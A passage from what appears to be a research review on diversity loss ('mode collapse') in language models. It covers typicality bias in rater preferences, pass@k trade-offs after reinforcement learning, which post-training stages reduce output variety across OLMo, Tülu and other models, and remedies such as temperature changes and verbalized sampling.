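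If α is 0.3 and β is 0.1, γ is 4. If the base model gives three equally good answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, raising those probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 87%, 11% and 2%. The effective number of answers, calculated from squared probabilities, falls from 2.6 to 1.3. Sampling whole answers from the base model at a temperature of 0.25 would have the same effect.

Better reward models wouldn't fix this bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfect estimate of raters' preferences can contain it, and that collecting more of the same data doesn't remove it.

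### Evidence for typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a public dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They measured typicality with two base models. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. When the typicality gap was one standard deviation larger, the odds that the more typical answer was rated more helpful were 42% to 47% higher.

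They also analysed all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for differences in correctness instead of excluding them, and the estimates fell only slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

The main weakness is that two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, organisation or completeness. A base model might well assign a higher probability to the clearer answer, and raters would have good reason to prefer it. Some of α could therefore reflect a preference for good writing.

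In another check, Zhang and colleagues tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs. The same problem is worse here because the pairs weren't matched on correctness, so the preferred answers may simply have been better. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one of the datasets, so that dataset can't directly show a human bias.

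The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole answer. With β at 0.1, γ would then be about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the three answers in the example would have probabilities of 51%, 30% and 19%. With β at 0.001, γ would again be 6.7. The measured bias could therefore have a large effect or hardly any, depending on the length of the answers and the strength of the penalty.

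In the abstract of the published version, Zhang and colleagues write that typicality bias "plays a central role in mode collapse". A correlation in ratings can't show how large that role is. They also got more varied answers through prompting, but a prompt could recover variety whatever had suppressed it. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, one with the original ratings and one with ratings adjusted to remove the bias, and compare how much variety each copy lost.

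### How close real training comes

All the formulas for the optimum describe a model that has finished learning. Real training stops after a limited number of steps and uses a tiny sample of the possible answers, so the trained model's answers can be much more varied than the optimum's.

In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot requests with a reward model, then counted the distinct answers it gave to prompts from *NoveltyBench*. The average was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after RLOO, a similar method. The standard errors were about 0.25, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193 on an embedding measure, while variety of wording rose. Unless the penalty was very strong, the optimum would have been close to one answer per prompt, and the model was far from it.

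In the 1-or-2 experiment, the opposite happened: most runs lost variety that the optimum would have kept. The formulas are therefore better for predicting which way training pushes than how much variety a particular model will lose.

### When more attempts favour the untrained model

Much of the evidence on RLVR uses a measure called pass@k. A model gets k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 measures whether the model can reach a right answer within 256 attempts.

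Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easy problem 90% of the time and never solves the hard one. Its average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on the first attempt at mathematics, programming and problems involving images, but the base models overtook them when both got tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In the researchers' own training runs, the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1)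 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. For 24 of the 25 problems the base model had solved, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning.

They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still did worse than the base model over many attempts, so making the sampling more random couldn't make up the difference. In another run, they added a KL penalty with β at 0.001. Pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower than without the penalty, which is surprising if the penalty protects variety, though they tried only one strength.

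*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover in a newer model, Qwen3-14B. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may be a difference of only one problem.

Pass@k measures variety only indirectly, because a model that solved every problem by the same method would score 100%. A fall in pass@k shows that training has made some ways of reaching a right answer rarer, but pass@k can rise without a model's answers becoming more varied.

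The formula for the optimum can't explain the fall, because when right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the optimum has a higher success rate than the reference model on every problem the reference model solves only some of the time. With β at 0.1, the success rate on the hard problem in the example would rise from 2% to 99.8%. Real training can miss that improvement because it samples so few attempts. Eight attempts at the hard problem will all be wrong 85% of the time, leaving no success to reinforce. Updates on other problems also change the network and can make the rare solution rarer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also attributes the fall to small samples, which can lead training to commit to the wrong one of a model's possible approaches.

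Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the fall to continued training on problems a model can already solve. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied synthetic data.) If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can barely improve this chance, known as pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often.

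In one test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model was solving 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16%, so most of the training was on problems it had nearly mastered.

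Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR teaches models no fundamentally new reasoning, but Chen and colleagues disagree. They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable. Chance probably accounts for some of these changes, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time. A second experiment is more persuasive. When they trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. With no successes to reinforce, this training could work only by making wrong answers less likely.

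The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it mainly improved pass@1 when the model had already learned from worked solutions to the same questions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a base-model checkpoint. However, Yue and colleagues sometimes needed hundreds of attempts per question before the base model outperformed the model trained with reinforcement learning, so a test that stops at 32 could miss this reversal.

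## At which stage of training is variety lost?

Researchers look for the stage at which variety is lost by giving a model the same prompts at several points in its training and seeing when its answers become more alike. Most developers release only the finished model, or the finished model and its base, so early studies mainly compared models before and after post-training.

### How alignment became the main suspect

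*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with RLHF wrote less varied summaries than models that had stopped at supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in another comparison. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony and colleagues) traces the loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward stage.

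In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used tests such as matching words with colours and found less variety of concepts in aligned models than in their base models. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), who introduced the term "generative monoculture", found that chatbots wrote positive reviews even of books that had divided human readers. West and Potts (2025) found that base models did better than their aligned versions on tasks that call for unpredictable answers, including creative writing.

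These results show that something between the base model and the chatbot reduces variety, but most can't identify the cause, because post-training combines new training methods, new data and a chat format that marks the model's text as a reply to a user. Kirk and colleagues came closer to identifying it by comparing two methods. But the two methods use different kinds of data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

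Studies of single training stages have traced the loss of variety to different ones. Karouzos and colleagues cite one study that found the steepest drop at DPO in models writing stories, and another that attributed the loss to supervised fine-tuning in models solving reasoning problems.

### Two routes through the same stages

Karouzos and colleagues chose OLMo 3 because its developers published a checkpoint, or saved copy, after every stage. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Each checkpoint answered each prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6, and the main score was the average distance between the answers' embeddings.

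Two of the finished models went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR in that order, but on different data. For supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 Think, which reasons before it answers, trained on about 2.3 million examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. OLMo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models. Six other models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

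The table shows how much variety each stage removed or added, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

In the first stage, Think lost nearly all the variety it would lose in total, while Instruct lost a large share at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data strongly influences at which stage the loss occurs, and that DPO removed little from Think because little was left to remove. When a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are probably alike too, so DPO has less difference to reinforce. By this account, the loss attributed to a stage depends partly on which stages came before it.

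The main problem is that Instruct's developers started from Think after its supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model, and fine-tuned it again on the Instruct data. Variety fell from 100% to 38% during Think's fine-tuning, rose to 62% during Instruct's, and then fell to 39% at DPO and 34% at the end. The apparent loss of 38% at Instruct's first stage is therefore a large loss followed by a partial recovery.

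That recovery shows that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the second round brought variety from 34% of the base level back to 93%. But on two of the 15 tasks, a test of following instructions and a collection of real user requests, Instruct was slightly less varied than Think at this point. These results fit the finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to reduce variety, and that whether it raises or lowers variety depends on the model and the data.

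The number of teachers is one possible explanation for the recovery. The Instruct data also left out the reasoning traces, added examples of using software tools, and was used to train a model that had already collapsed. Fine-tuning the base model directly on the Instruct data would have removed the last of these complications, but none of the 13 checkpoints was trained that way.

### Is reinforcement learning harmless on its own?

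The 93% for RL-Zero is only limited evidence that reinforcement learning does little damage without the earlier stages. These models gained little from their training, and training that barely changes what a model does will also preserve its variety. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

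On Alpaca, a set of general requests, three of the six RL-Zero models lost much more than the average, between 44% and 51% of the base model's variety. Across all tasks, the type of reward seemed to matter. On average, models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the variety, and models rewarded for writing working programs kept 88%.

The later stages of training had mixed effects on the other two models. Reinforcement learning slightly increased Think's variety, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this was because training without a KL penalty allowed the model to recover answers that earlier stages had suppressed. But reinforcement learning, also without a KL penalty, reduced Instruct's variety, and on the school mathematics problems it removed 37% of the base level in one step.

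### What happened without the reasoning

The Think model might give similar answers because its reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, which made the model answer directly. They report that variety didn't recover on any task and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), not in the format of its replies.

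Their own detailed results contradict the first part of that. The table gives the average distance between answers for six of the tasks.

| Task | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Contested questions | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |
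| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |

Removing the reasoning restored 84% of the lost variety in the Reddit summaries and 69% in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Some of this variety is probably undesirable, since the quality of the news summaries fell sharply. The conclusion holds for contested questions and mathematics, because the model's direct answers were nearly as alike as its reasoned ones.

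### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones?

The share of the lost variety that consisted of wrong answers depended heavily on the task. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and the 83% already mentioned on following instructions.

On the school mathematics problems, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 attempts were correct, and the correct answers were already much alike, with an effective number of 1.7 different answers. After post-training, about 15 of Think's attempts were correct, and the effective number of different correct answers had fallen to between 1.3 and 1.6 for the finished models.

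A further comparison suggests that even this kind of narrowing has a drawback. When answering without reasoning, Think solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, as did one of the RL-Zero models, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Using each model's most common answer out of 16 as its final answer raised accuracy by 15 points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for Think, presumably because Think repeated the same mistakes across its attempts.

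Stories, where base models give their most varied answers, can't be sorted into right and wrong in this way. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's variety, but their stories were no better than the base model's. Some of the lost stories were therefore presumably poor, but comparing two stories at a time doesn't show whether all the good ones have the same plot.

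### Does DPO do most of the damage?

In their study of character names, Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Liu (2026), *The Alignment Tax*, for the claims that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety while DPO reduces it, and that 40% to 79% of questions get a single answer after alignment. The two claims are based on different models, and the first is weaker than it sounds.

Liu compared training stages using Zephyr, a chatbot built on the base model Mistral 7B. Each version answered 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times. Software then grouped answers that shared enough two-letter sequences.

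| Version | Questions with all ten answers in one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 9.28 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3 | 8.63 |
| After DPO | 8 | 8.01 |

Liu names DPO as the main cause because the share of questions with a single group rose from 1.5% to 4.0%, a difference of five questions. The average number of groups fell by almost the same amount at both stages, so by this measure both reduced variety about equally.

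The model's uncertainty about the next token is better evidence for Liu's view. This uncertainty, measured as entropy, fell from 1.18 to 1.06 at supervised fine-tuning and then to 0.78 at DPO, a drop more than twice as large. But when Liu repeated the comparison of answers on Tülu 3, the pattern reversed, with the average number of groups falling from 9.46 to 9.02 at supervised fine-tuning and rising to 9.31 after DPO and RLVR.

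The figures of 40% (from the letter-based grouping) and 79% (from embeddings) describe a different model, Qwen3-14B, on the full set of 790 questions. On 200 of these questions, Qwen's average number of groups fell from 9.26 in the base model to 3.58 in the finished one, a far greater loss than Zephyr's. This is the most severe collapse in Liu's study, but outsiders can't assign it to a stage because Qwen's developers haven't published a checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning alone.

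It is also unclear how much of Qwen's uniformity is a fault. One of Liu's example questions is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. All ten answers correctly explain that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly, and a user wouldn't want a different answer. Liu also cut replies off at 40 tokens, which makes them look more alike. When replies to 50 of the questions were allowed up to 200 tokens, the share whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 32% to 8%.

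### Different models, different stages

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compared training stages using the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it more than DPO did in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, but DPO reduced it more in the 13-billion-parameter version. In a third set of checkpoints, from an open project that applied several methods to one model, the largest drop came at supervised fine-tuning. The branching factor then fell from 2.35 to 2.17 with DPO or 2.19 with RLHF.

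*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines variety within a story. (These are not the Li and colleagues who studied the choice of KL penalty.) The researchers cut human-written stories short and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model finish them. Human writers tend to stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump to another. They measured this unevenness by how much the distance between the embeddings of neighbouring sentences varied. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's writing was 8% less uneven than the original authors'. The gap grew to 15% after supervised fine-tuning and 22% after DPO, and stayed there after RLVR.

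The table puts these results together. The studies used different measures, so the percentages are only comparable within a row.

| Study | Model | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 Think, 7B | −62% | −4% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 Instruct, 7B | −38% | −23% |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | OLMo 2, 7B | −42% | −21% |
| *Beyond Surface Alignment* | OLMo 2, 13B | −15% | −26% |
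| Liu | Zephyr, 7B | −7% | −7% |
| Liu | Tülu 3, 8B | −5% | +3% (with RLVR) |
| Li and colleagues | OLMo, 32B | −8% | −8% |

No single stage is responsible in every model. DPO does not explain the collapse in Think, and supervised fine-tuning does not explain it in the larger OLMo 2. The answer can also depend on how variety is measured, even for the same model. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), which scores variety by how predictable each answer becomes given the earlier ones, found that OLMo 2 7B became less varied at every stage, including RLVR.

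### Is the convergence already in the base model?

Fortier and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for their view that post-training mostly reveals a convergence already present in the base model. One of those colleagues, Peter West, had earlier worked with Potts on research that helped attribute the loss of variety to alignment.

They first gave four models the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* after each stage of post-training and collected 50 answers to each request. The table shows the average similarity between a model's answers.

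| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already similar after the first stage, and mostly the same requests had the most uniform answers then and later. In the two Tülu models, the average distance between answers fell by about a third at DPO, which is more than the modest change Fortier and colleagues describe. The smaller Tülu model's average distance after supervised fine-tuning was 0.706, close to the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues measured between answers that express different ideas, so it may not indicate much repetition.

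A larger gap in this evidence is that the comparison begins after supervised fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues left out the base models because these need special prompts to produce usable answers. The table therefore can't show whether fine-tuning created the similarity or the base models already had it, so they designed two further experiments to find out.

### Can fine-tuning teach a model that time is a sandwich?

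The second experiment fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The metaphors taught the model the form "[topic] is a [something]" without suggesting what to compare the topics to. Its most common image for each topic, such as a river for time or a photograph for nostalgia, still made up 39% of its answers on average.

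Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each topic to the training data and trained the model again. When the metaphor used the image the model already produced most often, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image's share reached only 1% to 12%. When it compared the topic to food, for example time to a sandwich or nostalgia to a cupcake, the model never produced the comparison. The test prompt had the same wording as the training prompt, and each example appeared about 14 times during training.

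They conclude that fine-tuning data can amplify convergence but "not introduce" it, though their next test contradicts this. The model began to produce the sandwich metaphor when they put five to seven copies of it into the data. These copies made up less than 1% of the training examples, but about one in six of those containing metaphors.

The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that a model needs far fewer examples to learn an answer it already favours than one it would never have given. A few stray examples in a training set will tend to strengthen answers the model already favours, which could help to explain why a small part of OLMo 3's data was enough to establish the lighthouse stories. But developers train on millions of examples, and a habit of the chatbot that wrote them can occur thousands of times. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test changes to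 a training set as a whole.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained separate copies of three models towards each side of a cultural difference, such as individualism and collectivism. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions before completing one pass through the data, even when they had previously favoured the other side. The preference carried over to subjects outside the training data and to open-ended answers. DPO and RLHF produced the same kind of shift.

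Post-training can therefore create a uniform preference that the starting model didn't have. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice, because Dierking and colleagues deliberately made their data completely one-sided. The models could also already argue for either side on request. Making a model express only a minority view that it could already argue for may be much easier than teaching it an unusual metaphor for time.

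### Base models in an assistant's voice

In their third experiment, Fortier and colleagues tested three base models. In the plainest version, the models continued the prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". In another version, the words "Sure! Happy to help." came before the same prompt. This addition alone made the metaphors much more alike.

With the plain prompt, Llama compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. With the assistant's opening, 87% of its responses compared time to a river. The table shows each model's most common comparison with that opening.

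| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

This is the strongest evidence that post-training isn't needed for convergence. With four words of prompting and no fine-tuning, Llama's most common image made up 44% of its answers, averaged over the five topics. After the light fine-tuning in the second experiment, the share was 39%, so fine-tuning did not increase concentration for these prompts.

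The 87% figure for time is unrepresentative, however. The most common image's share ranged from 16% to 56% for the other four topics, and time also had the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Some of the contrast with the plain prompt is also an artefact, because the software that identified the images often failed on the looser sentences that the plain prompt produced.

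The favourite metaphors also changed during training. Llama's base model most often compared nostalgia to a time machine, language to a bridge and hope to a light. After fine-tuning, these became a photograph, a map and a compass, and only the river and the shadow stayed the same. OLMo 3's base model usually called time a thief, but all three metaphors printed from its post-trained versions call it a river. Three samples are too few to show a general change, but if there is one, post-training did more than reveal an existing preference. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model holds several competing associations and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones.

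Their tests with example metaphors support this. When the prompt began with well-known comparisons, such as life to a rollercoaster, Llama's base model called time a river 82% of the time. When the examples were sensible but less familiar, such as a library or a kettle, the river's share fell to 27%, and 26 different images made up most of the rest. The base model seemed to be matching how conventional the surrounding text was.

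An assistant's cheerful opening may be a cue of the same sort. Recent base models were probably trained on a good deal of text written by chatbots or in imitation of them, so they may have learned that "Sure! Happy to help" tends to precede a conventional metaphor. Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the others. If so, the convergence would exist before the model's own post-training but could still come from the post-training of earlier models. Running the same test on a base model from before 2022 would help settle this.

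### Do base models match the text they learned from?

A base model could also lose variety while learning to predict text, before it is trained as an assistant. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared the OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo model families with their public training text. They took openings of three to five tokens from the text and compared the next two to four tokens in the original with those a model generated.

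Each opening in the data usually has only one continuation, so variety can't be measured separately for each opening. The study instead used a relative of the Vendi Score, which divides the effective number of different pairs of opening and continuation by the effective number of different openings. This estimates how much variety the continuations add.

| Model | Training text | Sampling at temperature 1 | Always choosing the likeliest token |
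|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 339 | 297 | 219 |
| Pythia | 263 | 242 | 176 |
| GPT-Neo | 260 | 239 | 179 |

With ordinary sampling, the models' text was 8% to 12% less varied than the original. The gap also appeared in larger versions of OLMo and Pythia. In a test with openings of up to 32 tokens and continuations of up to 64, the gap ranged from 1.5% to 11% and was smaller with longer openings.

The score doesn't measure diversity collapse as users experience it. Models that always chose the most likely token gave the same answer every time they saw a given prompt, yet they still reached 65% to 69% of the training text's score because different prompts led to different continuations. Small gaps in the score therefore can't show whether a model repeats itself.

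The result suggests that base models are slightly narrower than their data even with ordinary sampling. In *Narrative Flattening*, the base model's jumps between subjects were 8% more even than human writers', which suggests the same. Neither study supports the idea that a base model continuing ordinary text is already as uniform as a chatbot.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the dispute over the base model is about what to compare a chatbot with. Suppose a base model has learned to imitate ten kinds of writer, all equally likely. Each has a different favourite image for time and uses it in 80% of answers, with the other 20% scattered across many images. If the prompt doesn't indicate who is writing, the model could imitate any of the ten, so each favourite appears in 8% of answers. The effective number of images, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities, is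 then about 16. If the prompt makes clear that an assistant is writing, the model uses the assistant's favourite in 80% of answers, and the effective number falls to about 1.6.

Suppose post-training then makes the model always write as the assistant. A researcher who compares the chatbot with the base model's plain continuations will correctly find that post-training removed nine tenths of the variety, while one who compares it with the base model writing in an assistant's voice will correctly find that it removed none. The methods of Karouzos and colleagues and of Fortier and colleagues differ in much the same way.

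The example doesn't explain every result. It predicts that post-training would leave the assistant's favourites unchanged, but in Llama three of the five changed. It also gives no reason for variety to keep falling once the model reliably writes as an assistant, yet variety fell substantially at DPO in both Tülu models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports two further patterns that are hard to explain if post-training only reveals what was already there. A model's outputs became less varied as it fitted its post-training data more closely and as the amount of that data grew. Larger post-trained models were also less varied than smaller ones, although this wasn't true of base models. A defender of that view could reply that more training, or a larger model, gives a more complete imitation of the assistant.

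The choice of task also affects the result. Metaphors about time have an obvious conventional answer that a base model will have read many times, so responses are likely to converge early. Questions from TruthfulQA have correct answers, which post-training is supposed to make more common. Stories have no conventional or correct answer, which may be why the base models' stories were the most varied outputs that Karouzos and colleagues measured and had so much variety to lose.

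Studies that begin partway through post-training can miss a loss that has already happened. Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further with preference methods and found that the number of meaningfully different answers held steady or rose. Their measure ignores differences in wording, which may partly explain why their results differ from those of studies of token entropy. Their starting model had also already been through Meta's post-training. Like OLMo 3 Think when it reached DPO, it may have had little variety left to lose.

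## Can the lost variety be recovered?

A remedy for diversity collapse can also be used to test its cause. If a different prompt or sampling setting makes a model's answers varied again, the model still had the variety, because its weights haven't changed. If further training restores the variety, the result is harder to interpret, since the training may have taught the model new answers instead of bringing back old ones.

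### Why raising the temperature isn't enough

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose between options in stated proportions, repeating each request 200 times at temperature 1. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A every time, and it switched to B when they swapped the proportions. Across seven sets of proportions, including an even choice among the numbers 1 to 5, it gave the same option in over 94% of calls. GPT-4o is an old model, but five other model families also favoured a single number when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100.

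A model gives every possible next token a score, and the difference between two scores determines how much likelier one token is than the other. A difference of 14 makes the higher-scoring token about 1.2 million times as likely. Jang and colleagues measured differences between the top two options of 3.75 to over 16. The software divides the scores by the temperature before sampling. At a temperature of 2, the highest OpenAI allows, a difference of 14 becomes 7, and the top option is still about 1,100 times as likely as the second. A 70/30 split between the two would need a temperature of about 17.

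The text would become incoherent long before that point. Suppose a model has two sensible options whose scores differ by 14, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens that each score 18 below the top option.

| Temperature | Top option | Other sensible option | All nonsense together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.00008% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 14% | 0.01% | 86% |
| 17 | 0.006% | 0.003% | 99.99% |

Filters such as min-p would remove the nonsense here, but they would also remove the other sensible option, because it is far less likely than the top one. In the *Artificial Hivemind* tests, min-p did little to increase variety.

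Experiments with stories show the same pattern. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, raising the temperature of ordinary fine-tuned models lowered the judged quality of their stories, and past a certain point further increases added no variety.

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the proportions in a single reply, it was almost exactly right, but this was an easy test because the instructions had already stated them. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, without giving the results. When GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different simulated people, 46% of its answers would have had to change to match the real results. When it estimated the whole distribution in one reply, the figure was 22%. The model therefore had information about the range of opinion that its individual answers didn't reflect.

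### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling uses that information. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for a single joke. A program can then pick one at random, either evenly or according to the stated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues argue that a collapsed model tends to give one particular reply to each prompt. That reply is the most typical joke if the user asks for one joke, but if the user asks for a distribution, it should resemble the range of jokes that the base model learned.

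They tested the method on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, collecting 30 answers to each prompt. The table shows how much the answers varied in meaning on average, on a scale where 100 means the answers are unrelated.

| What the prompt asks for | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
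| Reasoning, then five answers with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

The often-quoted 1.6- to 2.1-fold gain in diversity comes from asking a model for five answers with their probabilities rather than for one answer. Asking for five answers without probabilities produced 59% of that gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes.

Human raters, who scored the diversity of pairs of answers on a four-point scale, partly agreed. For jokes, asking for five answers raised the rating from 1.83 to 2.93, and also asking for probabilities raised it only slightly further, to 3.01. For stories, asking for five barely changed the rating (from 2.74 to 2.76), but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

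The scores may overstate how many different answers a user could get. If a model gave the same list of five jokes every time, 83% of the pairs among 30 jokes from six lists would still be different jokes. The set would look varied even though a user would never see a sixth joke. Users can ask in the prompt for less likely answers, such as those with probabilities below 0.01. In tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, variety increased as this limit fell.

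Zhang and colleagues also report that verbalized sampling raises diversity to 66.8% of the base model's level, which is different from restoring 66.8% of the lost diversity. If ordinary prompting had left a model with 30% of its base model's diversity, for example, reaching 66.8% would restore just over half of the loss.

According to the abstract, the method does not reduce safety or factual accuracy. It did reduce writing quality to some extent. Asking for five answers with probabilities lowered a judge model's scores for poems by 4.3 points out of 100 on smaller models and 2.7 on larger ones. Adding a reasoning step removed nearly all of the loss on small models and slightly raised the scores of large ones. Larger models also gained more variety.

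Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested verbalized sampling on two smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Variety in stories and book passages rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, and quality scores also rose. This is good evidence that the method works beyond the original experiments and that post-trained models retain a good deal of variety.

The extra variety can also improve synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition-style mathematics problems, then trained Qwen2.5 7B on the problems and another model's solutions to them. Average accuracy on three tests was 27.2% before training, 26.1% after training on problems requested in the ordinary way, and 32.7% after training on problems generated with verbalized sampling. Requesting five problems at a time without probabilities gave 30.5%.

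### Taking away the chat format

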